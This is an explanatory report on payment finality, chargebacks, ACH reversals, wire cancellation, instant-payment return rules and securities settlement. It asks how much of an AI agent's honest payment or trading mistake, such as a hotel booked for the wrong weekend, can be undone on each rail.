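# Settlement delays, chargebacks and reversal windows as protection against mistakes by AI agents that pay and trade

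## How a payment becomes final and where a mistake could be stopped

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for someone with little or no human approval of each one. Agents now shop, pay bills and trade, and they sometimes make mistakes. Whether the money comes back depends a lot on the payment rail, the system that moves the money under its own rules, such as a card network, a bank-transfer network or a blockchain. Some rails give a payer days or months to cancel a payment or get the money back, while others make a transfer final in seconds. The slow, reversible rails may be safer for agents, but only if several conditions hold at once. Those conditions are easier to see after following a single payment from start to finish.

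Agents today pay with card credentials that a user has stored or delegated, or by starting a transfer from a linked bank account. Some also hold and directly send stablecoins, which are blockchain tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar.

*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund note by Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), describes a shift from people clicking to pay to software deciding to pay. It found that adoption was still early and that people usually reviewed the final purchase. Payment firms have used AI since the 1980s, mostly to assess credit and fraud risk, but Davidovic and Tourpe see the main risk as an adaptive system making irreversible payments without proper controls. A language model can produce different payment instructions from identical prompts, and a payment rail will execute whichever instruction it receives.

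Suppose a traveller tells an agent to book two nights in Lisbon for about $400. It could go wrong in at least these ways:

- Wrong item: the agent books the right hotel for the wrong weekend.
- Wrong amount: it accepts a $4,000 rate, or misreads the currency.
- Wrong recipient: it sends the money to an account that does not belong to the hotel, through a slip or because a fraudulent page supplied the details.
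- Duplicate payment: it pays twice for one room.
- A purchase never asked for: the traveller wanted a list of prices and got a booking.

Delay can also cause duplicate payments. In *FinalityBench*, a test of how agents handle payments whose outcome is still uncertain, Sharma (2026) describes a case in which a merchant submits a charge at second 10 and it settles at second 300, but the message reporting the settlement goes missing. An agent that checks at second 121 sees only "submitted". If it concludes that the payment failed and submits the charge again under a new reference number, the customer pays twice. If it reuses the old number, the second request does nothing. Sharma's agent works for the seller, but a buyer's agent that retries after a checkout page freezes could make the same mistake.

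### One booking, step by step

Suppose the agent picks the wrong weekend and pays the $400 in advance with the traveller's card. The definitions below follow *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems* by CPMI, an international committee of central banks. The account of how card payments work comes from *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013), which summarises a Mastercard briefing for Federal Reserve analysts.

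The payment starts with an instruction, a message that orders it. Before that, the agent has to turn the traveller's request into a specific purchase, and this is where it picks the wrong weekend. Every system after that handles a valid $400 payment.

Authorization comes next. The hotel sends the card details through the network to the issuer, the bank that gave the traveller the card. Automated checks establish whether the card is valid, the account is open and in good standing, and $400 is available. Fraud controls also run along the way. None of these checks covers the dates of the stay. Mastercard reported an average network response time of 130 milliseconds. If the issuer approves, it sets aside $400 of the traveller's funds or credit, but no money has moved yet.

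Clearing is the exchange of information about who owes what. The hotel stores its approved charges in a batch and sends them, typically at least once a day, to the acquirer, the bank that handles its card payments. The network sorts the charges by issuing bank and sends each issuer the details.

Settlement discharges the obligation. The network adds up everything each bank owes and is owed, then moves one net sum per bank instead of transferring the $400 separately. The issuer posts the charge to the traveller's account, and most hotels would have the money within 24 hours of submitting the batch.

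Finality is the point after which nobody can undo a transfer under the system's own rules unless the recipient agrees. The CPMI glossary treats final settlement as a legally defined moment and distinguishes it from a provisional transfer, which somebody still has the right to revoke. Card payments don't fit this distinction neatly, because the traveller can still dispute the charge after the banks have settled. If the dispute succeeds, the original transfer stays on the books, but the network debits the hotel's bank and credits the traveller's in a later settlement, even if the hotel objects. For the traveller, the payment therefore becomes final when the right to dispute it runs out, which can be long after the money moved.

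An instant bank transfer does all of this in seconds. *The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, Regulation E, and Instant Payment Services* (Benton, 2025) lists transfers on both US instant services, FedNow and RTP, as irrevocable. Benton also points out that a bank may have to refund a consumer for an unauthorized transfer even when it has no right to recover the money through FedNow. A final transfer can therefore leave the bank, rather than the consumer, with the loss.

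The two versions of the booking also differ in who initiates the transfer. Card payments are pull payments, in which the recipient collects the money with the payer's permission. FedNow and RTP carry only push payments, in which the payer sends it. To collect by card, a hotel needs a bank, called an acquirer, to sponsor it into the network. The acquirer has to pay if the hotel cannot meet its obligations, so there is normally a solvent party on the receiving side. A push payment goes to whatever account the instruction names, so if the agent has the wrong account, the money goes to a stranger who may never have promised anyone to return it.

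### What people mean by "reversible"

A hold is a deliberate delay before money reaches the recipient, during which the payer can cancel. Suppose an AI agent books a hotel for the wrong weekend and pays the $400 by bank transfer. If the traveller's bank waited an hour before releasing the transfer, and the traveller noticed the mistake and cancelled within that hour, the hotel would never receive the money. The sum that a card issuer sets aside when it authorizes a payment is also called a hold, but it protects the hotel, by making sure the traveller does not spend the money elsewhere before the charge clears.

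A right of reversal lets the payer, or the payer's bank, demand money back after it has left. The period in which they can do so is the reversal window. Cards use the chargeback, which sends a disputed payment back through the network. Herbst-Murphy describes it as a remedy for when talking to the merchant has failed, with time limits and a set of permitted reasons. These include a merchant processing the same charge twice, goods that never arrived or were not as described, and a subscription that keeps billing after cancellation. The merchant can contest the claim.

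A compensating action is a new action that offsets the old one without cancelling it. The hotel might refund the $400, or $350 after a fee, depending on the booking terms or its goodwill. The traveller may still lose the fee or have to pay more for the weekend they wanted.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies an agent's actions by their effect on the world outside the agent. Sharma's benchmark builds on this classification.

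| Class | Condition | Example | Cost of undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action leaves the outside world unchanged | Reading a web page | None |
| Reversible | Some second action restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a file, then deleting it | That of the second action, usually small |
| Compensable | No exact inverse exists, but another action leads to an acceptable state | Booking a ticket, then cancelling for a fee | Always above zero |
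| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive | A settled financial transaction | Full correction is impossible |

Zhai and colleagues use "idempotent" only for actions that change nothing. Engineers normally use it for any action that has the same effect done twice as done once, and Zhai and colleagues' own formula matches this broader sense. Switching on a setting satisfies the formula but falls outside their class because it changes something. The broader sense, which payment engineers use, also matters here because it describes Sharma's retry under the old reference number.

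Their main conclusion is that the cost of undoing an action depends on the action itself, so a more capable agent cannot reduce it afterwards. Changing the tools can help, for instance by adding a way to cancel or delaying the irreversible step. A hold does both. They also define a reversibility ratio, the share of the tools available for a task that are idempotent or reversible. A booking agent that can search, read reviews, fill a basket, make a booking it can cancel for a fee, and send an instant transfer would score 3/5. I would not put much weight on this ratio for payments, because it does not measure how much money each tool can move, and the instant transfer alone can irreversibly send the whole $400.

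The label "irreversible" for settled payments is also an assumption. Their experiments used simulated tools whose classes they had assigned in advance. A settled card payment may stay open to dispute for some time, as the booking shows, so its class depends on the payment rail and the date. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) partly accounts for this by grading a trade within a cancellation window as partially reversible, but it grades executing a payment as irreversible.

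Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set a stricter test. An undo counts as exact restoration only if there is a full record of the earlier state, that state can be restored without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A payment that has reached a hotel fails the last condition even if it is fully refunded, because the hotel may have turned another guest away. In their view, a refund alone does not show that the remaining consequences are limited. They also examined the safety labels that tools carry under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. These labels can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but they have no field for the cost of compensation or the length of an undo window, so an agent that relied on them alone could not tell a refundable booking from a non-refundable one.

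### Why a delay looks like protection

Accident researchers have long taken seriously the idea that slowness is protective. The sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued 1999) calls a system tightly coupled when its processes run fast and nobody can turn them off or isolate the part that failed. The steps follow a fixed order and cannot wait until someone attends to them, there is only one way to reach the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or people. A loosely coupled system has time and spare resources, so a failure in one place need not spread. Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* gives the university as an example of loose coupling, since people there can retract or delay a mistaken decision. It also lists banking and financial systems among those to which the theory applies.

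Only half of Perrow's theory applies to the hotel booking. His "normal accidents" require both tight coupling and complexity, meaning small failures that interact in ways nobody foresaw. A $400 payment for the wrong weekend is tightly coupled, because nobody can stop it once it starts, but anyone can understand what went wrong. It is more like Perrow's dam than his nuclear plant. Many agents reacting to one another in a market would come closer to meeting both conditions.

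Settlement lag, the time between agreeing a payment and settling it, seems to give a payment system slack. In a Federal Reserve note, *Pay-by-Bank and the Merchant Payments Use Case*, Hwang (2025) observes that customers may never notice an operational failure in a deferred settlement system if somebody fixes it before settlement. On an instant system, customers notice the same failure at once, and a fraudulent debit may be irreversible. The same reasoning seems to apply to mistakes by AI agents.

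Hwang's reasoning about outages does not easily extend to mistaken purchases. An operator can see and repair an outage, but a mistaken purchase looks normal to the operator, and the person who could recognise it may have no power to intervene. With card payments, for example, the issuer has to honor a hotel charge if the hotel and its bank submit it on time, so the hours between authorization and settlement are not a cancellation period for the traveller. That delay exists because banks process payments in batches and settle net amounts.

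Perrow warns that designers of loosely coupled systems tend to rely on safety margins that happen to exist, and so neglect to install even obvious safeguards. In tightly coupled systems, buffers must be designed in because there is no time to improvise them. Moving agents from batch transfers to instant ones removes any accidental margin the lag provided, and any replacement has to be a deliberately built hold or reversal right.

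Whether either kind of delay would rescue the traveller's $400 comes down to four conditions.

1. Someone notices in time. The agent gets an ordinary confirmation for the wrong weekend, and a traveller who delegated the booking in order not to think about it may find out at the front desk.
2. The error is a valid ground for reversal. With a hold that allows free cancellation, the traveller needs no reason. A chargeback requires one, and the hotel delivered exactly the room that the agent ordered.
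3. The money is still within reach. A hotel with an acquirer behind it is easy to find. A thief who has already moved the funds on is not.
4. The delay costs less than it saves. Every correct payment waits along with the mistaken ones, and someone carries the risk meanwhile. Mastercard estimates its own exposure by multiplying average daily volume by the average number of days between authorization and settlement, which came to about $38 billion in its 2012 annual report.

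A longer delay gives people more time to notice a mistake, but it also raises the cost of every correct payment. If an agent makes a booking for a badly chosen weekend, a longer delay doesn't make that choice valid grounds for a dispute. If the money has already left the account, the recipient can spend it before anyone notices the mistake.

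## What card, bank and instant payment rules let a payer undo

The longest periods for getting money back start after a payment is made and have little to do with how long the payment takes to settle. A cardholder often has about four months to dispute a charge that cleared within a day, and a US consumer has about two months to reject an unauthorized bank debit that settled overnight. But most of these rights cover something a merchant, biller or thief did wrong. If an agent books the wrong weekend and the hotel honours the booking, almost no rule entitles the traveller to get the $400 back. A refund depends on the hotel's cancellation terms or on someone's goodwill.

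### Cards

After a charge is authorized, the merchant submits it for payment, a step called capture. The hotel can void the charge until the day's batch closes. The acquirer Elavon's merchant guide, *Visa transactions*, recommends a void over a refund while the batch is open. The traveller can ask for a void but has no right to one.

Some card payments have no interval between authorization and clearing. Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023) describes a dual-message system, in which clearing usually follows authorization within a day, and a single-message system, in which one message authorizes and clears the payment at the time of purchase. Issuers can file chargebacks on both kinds of payment, although the permitted reasons vary, so the right to dispute a charge does not depend on the settlement delay.

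US credit cardholders also have a legal right to dispute billing errors, which no card network can take away. The right is part of Regulation Z, the federal consumer credit rule, and the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* gives the text with official commentary. The issuer must receive the cardholder's written notice within 60 days after it sent the first statement showing the charge. Because the 60 days start with the statement, someone who buys at the beginning of a monthly cycle has roughly 90 days from the purchase. The issuer must acknowledge the notice within 30 days and resolve the claim within two complete billing cycles, or 90 days at most.

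Meanwhile, the cardholder does not have to pay the disputed amount. The issuer may not try to collect it or report it as delinquent, though it may subtract it from the available credit. A cardholder who pays through the issuer's automatic payment plan can stop the debit only if the notice arrives at least three business days before the payment date. The issuer may also credit the account temporarily while it investigates. Once the deadline for resolving the claim has passed, it cannot take that credit back, even if it later finds evidence that there was no error.

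Regulation Z covers only certain "billing errors". They include:

- a charge by someone who had no actual, implied or apparent authority to use the card
- goods or services that the consumer did not accept, or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed
- a payment or refund that the issuer failed to credit
- the issuer's own arithmetic mistakes.

The CFPB's examples of "not delivered as agreed" are late delivery, delivery to the wrong place, the wrong quantity and goods different from those ordered. In each, the merchant failed to supply what it had promised. In the Lisbon case, the hotel kept its promise of a room for the dates the agent chose. The traveller might argue instead that the agent had no authority to book those dates, but *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), by Chargeflow, a company that handles disputes for merchants, found no CFPB rule or guidance on how the authority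 test applies to AI agents.

#### The networks' own deadlines

Visa and Mastercard add longer periods by contract with their member banks. ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa* (2024) lists 24 grounds for a Visa dispute. Twenty have a 120-day limit, including fraud, an incorrect amount, duplicate processing and services not provided. The other four, mostly about authorization, have a 75-day limit. One entry was out of date because the rules Visa (2024) published that April had already moved late submission of a charge from a 120-day ground to a 75-day one. Chargeflow still gives 120 days as the standard limit for cardholders.

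The period for filing a dispute can start later than the purchase. According to Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language*, when a merchant goes bankrupt, the 120 days run from the last date on which the cardholder expected the goods or services, up to 540 days after Visa processed the payment. If a traveller pays for a hotel 300 days ahead and it closes before the stay, the issuer can file a dispute until day 420. This window is one of the longest on any payment rail because the customer may not be able to discover the problem any earlier.

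Mastercard's periods are similar. Elavon's *Mastercard transactions Chargeback reason codes* gives 120 days from the transaction to dispute a payment the cardholder did not authorize. Such payments accounted for 41% of the Mastercard chargebacks in Elavon's 2024 figures. Mastercard's code 34 covers errors at the point of sale, such as double charges and wrong amounts. Mastercard cut the period for that code from 120 to 90 days in 2019, according to Chase's *Chargeback Reason Code User Guide* (2021).

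An agent's duplicate payment may fall outside these grounds. Quavo's *Duplicate Processing or Paid by Other Means 12.6*, documentation from a dispute-software company, describes the Visa ground as covering a single transaction that went through more than once, or a purchase the cardholder also paid for another way. Suppose a hotel's checkout page freezes while an agent is booking a room, and the agent tries again. If the hotel records one booking and charges for it twice, the traveller has a good claim. If it records two bookings, the ground may not apply, because the hotel has processed two separate transactions once each and held two rooms. Mastercard's wording, which covers a cardholder debited more than once for the same good or service, seems to leave the same gap.

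A wrong amount raises a similar problem. The traveller can dispute the difference if the hotel agreed to $400 but charged $4,000. That ground isn't available if the agent accepted a $4,000 rate, because the hotel charged the agreed amount.

The most useful chargeback ground for an honest mistake may be Mastercard's rule for cancelled travel services, which applies when the customer has cancelled and the merchant has not processed the credit due. If an agent books the wrong weekend at a refundable rate, the traveller can cancel for any reason and seek a chargeback if the hotel doesn't issue the refund. This ground usually doesn't help with a non-refundable rate, because the hotel owes no credit.

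#### Who holds the money during a dispute

Only the issuer can start a chargeback, so the traveller has to persuade it first. A Mastercard dispute then moves the money back and forth:

1. **First chargeback.** The issuer sends the charge back with a reason. Mastercard credits the issuer and debits the hotel's acquirer. The acquirer normally passes the debit on, and the payment processor Adyen tells merchants to expect it a few days after the first notice.
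2. **Second presentment.** The acquirer can accept the loss or reject the chargeback with evidence, such as a booking confirmation that shows the dates. If it rejects, Mastercard moves the money back to the acquirer.
3. **Pre-arbitration.** The issuer can give up or explain why the evidence fails. The acquirer has 30 calendar days to answer, and if it does nothing it pays.
4. **Arbitration.** The issuer can ask Mastercard to decide. The acquirer has 10 calendar days to respond, but silence at this stage only sends the case on for a ruling. Mastercard looks at the merits and at whether both banks followed the procedure, and it may add fees. The losing bank has 45 days to appeal.

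The hotel is without the money after the first chargeback, and the issuer is without it if the hotel's bank contests the chargeback. Whether the traveller has the money at any point depends on how the issuer treats the account.

Visa fraud disputes follow a somewhat different order. In Elavon's guide, the acquirer has 30 days to contest the dispute, the issuer has 30 days to respond, and the acquirer has 10 more to escalate. An issuer that files on day 120 could face arbitration around day 190, so a merchant may wait more than six months after a sale to learn whether it keeps the money.

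#### What card issuers do voluntarily

Cardholders can win disputes more often than the written grounds suggest. In *Finality does not exist in payments*, the payments writer Patrick McKenzie (2022) reports that entry-level employees at issuers make almost all the decisions that matter, and that similar cases can end very differently. He says issuers with "premium" customers side with them more often as a business decision.

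Issuers have a commercial reason to refund customers who dispute a charge. In Javelin's *Chargebacks* (2026), 76% of issuers saw customers use a card more after winning a non-fraud dispute, while 27% saw them use it less after losing one. Regulation Z also permits an issuer to correct an alleged error without investigating it. An issuer might therefore refund a good customer for a $400 hotel booking made for the wrong weekend. It would then have to absorb the cost or file a chargeback that the hotel could probably defeat.

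The card networks have taken different approaches to purchases by agents. American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. Visa's rulebook has expressly addressed agents since April 2026, as the law firm FBT Gibbons notes in *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*. Chargeflow reports that the rulebook's October 2026 edition makes the cardholder responsible for the agent provider's actions and creates no new dispute procedure. That edition also requires order confirmations to stay available for at least 120 days, which matches Visa's standard dispute period.

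### ACH transfers

ACH is the US network for batched bank transfers, and its operator association, Nacha, writes the rules. A company can use it to collect money from a customer's account (an ACH debit), and a payer can use it to send money (an ACH credit). Nacha's rules let the originator, whoever starts the transfer, correct certain mistakes. In an ACH credit the originator may be the payer, so the payer may be able to correct some mistakes made by an AI agent.

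In an ordinary ACH return, the bank that receives the transfer can send an entry back because the account is closed, the number is invalid or there is not enough money to cover a debit. Under Nacha's rules, the return generally has to reach the originating bank by the opening of business on the second banking day after settlement. This short period is for payments that cannot go through, and it gives the payer no general right to change their mind.

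Consumers have much longer to reject a debit they did not authorize. Their bank can return it up to 60 calendar days after settlement, once they have signed a statement that it was unauthorized. The same period applies to a debit that broke the terms of a valid authorization, for example because the biller took too much or collected too early. The originating bank must accept the return and recover the money from the biller, and it bears the loss if the biller has disappeared.

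Businesses usually have only two banking days to have an unauthorized debit returned. A company that lets an agent approve suppliers' debits would therefore need to check its account almost daily, while a household could find the same problem on a monthly statement and still be in time.

Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, gives consumers a separate claim against their own bank. A consumer has 60 days from the statement to report an unauthorized or incorrect transfer, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z*. If the bank needs more than 10 business days to investigate, it generally has to credit the account provisionally.

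The two 60-day periods start at different times. Suppose a debit settles on day 0 and first appears on a statement on day 30. The consumer can report it until day 90, but the bank's right to return it through ACH ends around day 60. For the last month, the consumer is still protected, but the bank may have to pay without being able to return the debit.

Consumers can also stop a recurring debit before it happens. Regulation E lets them order the bank to stop a payment at least three business days before the scheduled date, without showing that anyone made an error. If an agent signs up for an unwanted subscription paid this way, a user who notices in time can stop the next debit. The order doesn't cancel the underlying contract, so the user may still owe the money.

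#### Reversing an originator's mistake

Nacha lets an originator reverse an entry if it:

- duplicated an earlier entry
- went to, or collected from, the wrong party
- was for the wrong amount
- took money earlier, or sent it later, than the originator intended.

A narrow exception also covers certain payroll payments. The originator must send the reversal within five banking days after the mistaken entry settled, and within 24 hours of discovering the mistake. It must reverse the full amount and then send a correct entry if one is due. Nacha treats reversals for other reasons as improper, including those made because the originator never had the funds for the payment.

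This reversal rule is the clearest written remedy for a payer's own mistake on any of these rails. If an agent sends the hotel $4,000 instead of $400, pays it twice or uses a stranger's account number, the originator can attempt a reversal. For many consumers, though, the originator is their bank or a payment app, and the consumer has to ask it to act in time. If the agent pays the right hotel the right amount for the wrong weekend, the transfer contains no error to reverse.

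Even a permitted reversal may not recover the money. It is a new debit to the recipient's account, and the recipient's bank can return the debit unpaid if the account is empty or closed. After five banking days, the originating bank can still ask the recipient's bank to return the money, and since 2024 Nacha has allowed it to do so for any reason. The recipient's bank must answer within ten banking days but can refuse.

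### Wires

Wires carry larger and more urgent payments, and the sender has much less time to cancel them. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted, governs wires. Section 4A-211 lets a sender cancel an order for any reason if the bank has a reasonable opportunity to act on the cancellation before accepting the order.

A sending bank accepts the order by carrying it out. The recipient's bank accepts it when the money arrives, if not earlier. On Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's wire system, the money arrives almost as soon as the sending bank releases the payment. If the agent schedules a wire for Friday and the traveller notices the mistake on Thursday, the traveller should be able to cancel the wire easily, but may have only minutes to cancel an immediate one.

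After acceptance, the sender generally needs the receiving bank to agree. Once the recipient's own bank has accepted the payment, even an agreed cancellation works only for an unauthorized payment or one of three mistakes:

- a duplicate
- a payment to someone with no right to receive it
- a payment of more than the recipient was due.

The recipient's bank can then try to recover the money from its customer under the general law of mistake and restitution. These categories overlap heavily with Nacha's reasons for a reversal. Neither covers a booking for the wrong weekend, because the hotel was due $400 for the room the agent booked.

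A wrong account number is especially dangerous in a wire transfer. Under Article 4A, if the name and number on an order refer to different people, the recipient's bank can usually rely on the number unless it knows about the conflict. The agent could write the hotel's name correctly and still pay a stranger. Regulation E doesn't protect the consumer either, because it excludes wires.

#### Hold harmless agreements

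McKenzie argues that wires can nevertheless be reversed in practice. An operations employee at the sending institution phones a counterpart at the receiving one and explains the mistake, and they agree, often within minutes, on what to do with the money. They then record the agreement in a short "hold harmless" document, in which the sending institution promises to cover the receiving institution if a court later finds that it should not have returned the payment.

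The written indemnity makes it easier for the receiving bank to agree to a cancellation, because that bank takes a risk when it removes money from a customer's account. Article 4A already makes a sender liable for losses and legal costs when a bank agrees to cancel an accepted order.

McKenzie suggests that banks reverse billions of dollars this way within a few days, but he gives no data for the estimate. He says this works because wires usually connect sophisticated parties acting in good faith, go through banks with a strong reputation for honesty, and are large enough to justify a person's attention. He adds that most payments are not worth that attention, and that international wires are materially more likely to become final by accident.

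An agent's $400 transfer to a small hotel abroad has almost none of these advantages. The sender's bank may decide that a phone call costs too much, and the receiving bank may have no relationship with it that gives a reason to cooperate. A company whose agent sends $4 million to the wrong supplier has a much better chance if it notices before the supplier moves the money. Hold harmless agreements therefore protect best against large mistaken payments between institutions that trust each other.

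### Instant payments

Article 4A's right to cancel before acceptance also applies to transfers on FedNow and RTP, but the recipient's bank accepts so quickly that the right has almost no practical use. The remaining option is a request for return, a standard message in which the sending bank identifies the payment and asks for the money back.

The receiving bank can refuse the request, or it can agree and send a new payment back. Neither network requires a refund merely because the sender made a mistake. The bank will often need its customer's consent, and that customer may have spent the money. If the request succeeds, the original payment remains final and the new payment is a compensating action, in the sense used in the earlier booking example.

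The UK's Faster Payments system also makes transfers final in practice almost at once, but UK law gives banks duties when a payer supplies the wrong account details. The Payment Services Regulations 2017 require the payer's bank to make reasonable efforts to recover the money and the recipient's bank to cooperate, though they don't guarantee a refund. If the banks fail to recover it, the payer can ask in writing for information that would help with a legal claim.

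Scam victims have a stronger claim. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most consumers whom a criminal tricked into sending a Faster Payment, up to £85,000, if they claim within 13 months. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. The rule does not cover a payer's own mistake or an ordinary dispute with a seller. Banks may also hold an outgoing payment for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026). The bank decides whether to hold a payment, and an agent's ordinary hotel booking would give it no reason to suspect fraud.

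The rules of Pix, the instant payment system run by Brazil's central bank, separate fraud from other disputes even more explicitly. A customer can press a dispute button in the bank's app, and The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that the recipient's bank must then freeze whatever remains of the disputed money. The two banks have up to seven days to assess the claim. If they find fraud, the victim gets the money back within 11 days of filing. But the central bank excludes payments to the wrong Pix key (the phone number, email address or other label that identifies an account), buyer's remorse and commercial disagreements. Those exclusions cover most of the mistakes an agent is likely to make.

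The Reserve Bank of India also found that merchant payment networks typically offer chargebacks, while account-to-account transfers have "no comparable safeguard". It has proposed delaying some of these transfers, but the proposal exempts merchant payments, so it would not have helped with the hotel booking.

### Is any payment truly final?

McKenzie argues more broadly that no payment is absolutely final. He treats finality as a probability that depends on the payment rail, the facts, the relationship between the parties and the law. His extreme example is a theft of about $70 million in Bitcoin in 2016, which the US government partly undid in 2022. He also points to Zelle, a US service for sending money between bank accounts. Regulation E can require a bank to refund a customer for a Zelle transfer, even though some banks treat these transfers as final because Zelle has no process for reversing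 them.

A payer can still get money back after an instant payment. The recipient can agree to return it, a court can order the recipient to return it, or the payer's bank can refund the payer and bear the loss itself.

However, the reversals McKenzie describes do little to protect a payer whose agent makes an honest mistake. The Bitcoin recovery took the US government more than five years, and Regulation E requires a refund only if the transfer was unauthorized or otherwise qualifies as an error. If the agent had authority and the recipient refuses to return the money, the payer has to go to court, and few people would sue a foreign hotel over $400. McKenzie writes that payment rails provide predictability instead of finality. On FedNow, RTP and Pix, a payer can predict fairly well that nobody will have to return a payment made on a mistaken but authorized instruction.

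### Windows and grounds compared

A payment can settle quickly and still have a long reversal window. The UK scheme shows this most clearly, because a Faster Payment reaches the recipient in seconds, yet a scam victim has 13 months to claim. A card purchase that clears immediately can also remain open to a chargeback for months. ACH takes a day or two at most to settle, but a consumer's bank has 60 days to return an unauthorized debit.

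In the short window before a wire is accepted or a recurring debit falls due, the payer can usually cancel for any reason, whoever made the mistake. After payment, the problem has to fit a specific ground for reversal. A traveller who notices a booking for the wrong weekend in time to stop a scheduled payment can therefore be better off than one who has 120 days to dispute a card charge.

The last column of the table shows which rights cover an honest mistake by the payer or the payer's agent, assuming the agent had authority to pay.

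| Rail and right | Who can use it | Window | Honest mistake covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit card: billing error under Regulation Z | Cardholder | 60 days from the first statement showing the charge | No |
| Visa dispute | Issuer, usually for the cardholder | Mostly 120 days, some 75; up to 540 days after processing in some cases of non-delivery | No, unless the merchant owes a refund under its own terms |
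| Mastercard chargeback | Issuer, usually for the cardholder | 120 days for unauthorized payments; 90 for code 34 errors | No, unless the merchant owes a refund under its own terms |
| ACH: stopping a recurring debit | Consumer | Until three business days before the scheduled date | **Yes**, for any reason |
| ACH: ordinary return | Receiving bank | Two banking days after settlement | No, except where a wrong account number is invalid |
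| ACH: unauthorized consumer debit | Consumer, through their bank | 60 calendar days after settlement | No |
| ACH: reversal | Originator | Five banking days after settlement, and 24 hours after discovery | **Partly**: duplicate, wrong party, wrong amount or wrong payment date |
| Wire: cancellation before acceptance | Sender | Often minutes, longer for a scheduled wire | **Yes**, for any reason |
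| Wire: cancellation after the recipient's bank accepts | Sender, if that bank agrees | No fixed period | **Partly**: duplicate, recipient not entitled or excessive amount |
| FedNow and RTP: request for return | Sending bank | No guaranteed right to a refund | Only by courtesy |
| UK Faster Payments: wrong account details | Payer, through their bank | No guaranteed right to a refund | **Partly**: banks must try to recover the money |
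| UK Faster Payments: scam reimbursement | Consumer | 13 months | No |
| Pix: dispute button | Payer | Refund within 11 days of filing if the banks find fraud | No |

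## What can be undone in securities trading and on blockchains

A US share trade settles one business day after the buyer and seller agree to it, but neither can use that day to back out. A blockchain payment can take up to an hour to become reliably final, and the sender has no right to recall it during that time either. Both delays exist for reasons that have little to do with mistaken orders. Undoing a mistake requires a narrow exchange rule, the other side's consent, or a hold built in beforehand.

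### Why a trade binds before it settles

Suppose an investor asks an AI agent to buy 1,000 shares in one company, but the agent buys shares in another company with a similar name, at $40 each. The trade becomes binding at execution, when the exchange matches the order with a seller's. The investor then owes $40,000 and the seller owes 1,000 shares. Settlement is the later exchange of the money for the shares.

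The SEC, the US securities regulator, limits how long that swap can take. Under its rule (Federal Register, 2023), the time runs from "the date of the contract". The parties can choose a later settlement date only if they agree on it when they trade, and discovering a mistake the next morning does not reopen the contract.

Firms use the interval to check the trade and pay for it. When an investment manager buys shares for several funds, the checking has three steps:

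1. **Allocation.** The manager tells the broker how to divide the shares among the funds.
2. **Confirmation.** The broker sends back the details of the trade.
3. **Affirmation.** The manager, or the custodian bank that holds the funds' assets, agrees to the details or reports a discrepancy.

Before a trade settles, the buyer finds the cash and the seller makes sure the shares are available. A clearing house, which guarantees trades between brokers, offsets purchases against sales so that each firm delivers only the difference.

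These checks catch disagreements between two sets of records. If the manager ordered 1,000 shares and the broker recorded 10,000, affirmation should expose the error. But if the agent ordered shares in the wrong company, every record names that company and the trade goes through.

Two institutions that negotiated a trade directly can still agree to cancel it. Some firms warned the SEC that a strict same-day deadline for paperwork might encourage cancellations when the paperwork was late. Cancelling is harder for an AI agent that buys shares on an exchange, because it usually doesn't know who sold them and the clearing house has promised the seller that the trade will complete.

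The investor could refuse to pay. The SEC's economic analysis compares this to a call option, a right to buy at a fixed price that the holder can abandon if the price falls. If the shares dropped to $36 before settlement, refusing to pay would save the investor $4,000 and leave the broker with the loss, which it could try to recover from the investor. A longer settlement period makes this option more valuable because the price has more time to move. Brokers may pass the expected cost on to all their customers, so the SEC treated a shorter option as a benefit of faster settlement.

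### From five days to one

US share trades customarily settled five business days after the trade date until the SEC adopted a three-day standard in 1993. The SEC shortened the standard to two days in 2017 and to one business day, known as T+1, from 28 May 2024 (SEC, 2023).

The main reason for shortening the settlement cycle was the risk that a firm would fail before completing its trades. If trading volume stays the same, a shorter cycle leaves fewer unsettled trades at any moment, so the clearing house has less to lose if a member defaults. It can then ask its members for less collateral, known as margin. Margin calls tend to rise when markets are volatile and cash is scarce. In January 2021, during the surge in meme stocks, some brokers stopped customers from making certain trades.

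The shorter settlement cycle quickly reduced the average clearing fund from $12.8 billion to $9.8 billion, according to DTCC (2024), the company that runs the main US clearing house and securities depository. In Perrow's terms, the longer cycle looked like slack, but it also left more trades exposed to another party's failure.

Most of the objections in the Federal Register concerned cross-border trades. An overseas manager may need to exchange currency before paying for US shares, and currency trades usually settle in two days. The US market closes at 4 pm New York time, and many US currency desks close about an hour later. Commenters expected more failed trades, higher borrowing costs and a need for night staff.

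In currency trading, too, the right to cancel a payment can expire before the trade is complete. Banks have a "unilateral cancellation deadline", after which they can no longer be certain of recalling a payment instruction. According to an association of alternative investment managers, the gap between that deadline and receipt of the other currency can last well over one business day.

The clearest argument for allowing time to fix problems concerned new share offerings. SIFMA, a securities industry association, said problems with transfer agents, local courts or foreign parties often appear after an offering is priced, and one day might be too short to resolve them. The SEC partly agreed. It had planned to require next-day settlement (T+1) for offerings priced after 4:30 pm, but allowed two days instead, down from the previous four.

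The SEC also acknowledged that T+1 would leave less time to correct errors in ordinary trades. It expected automation to offset this and required central matching services, which compare the two sides' records, to reduce manual work.

### What happened to failed trades

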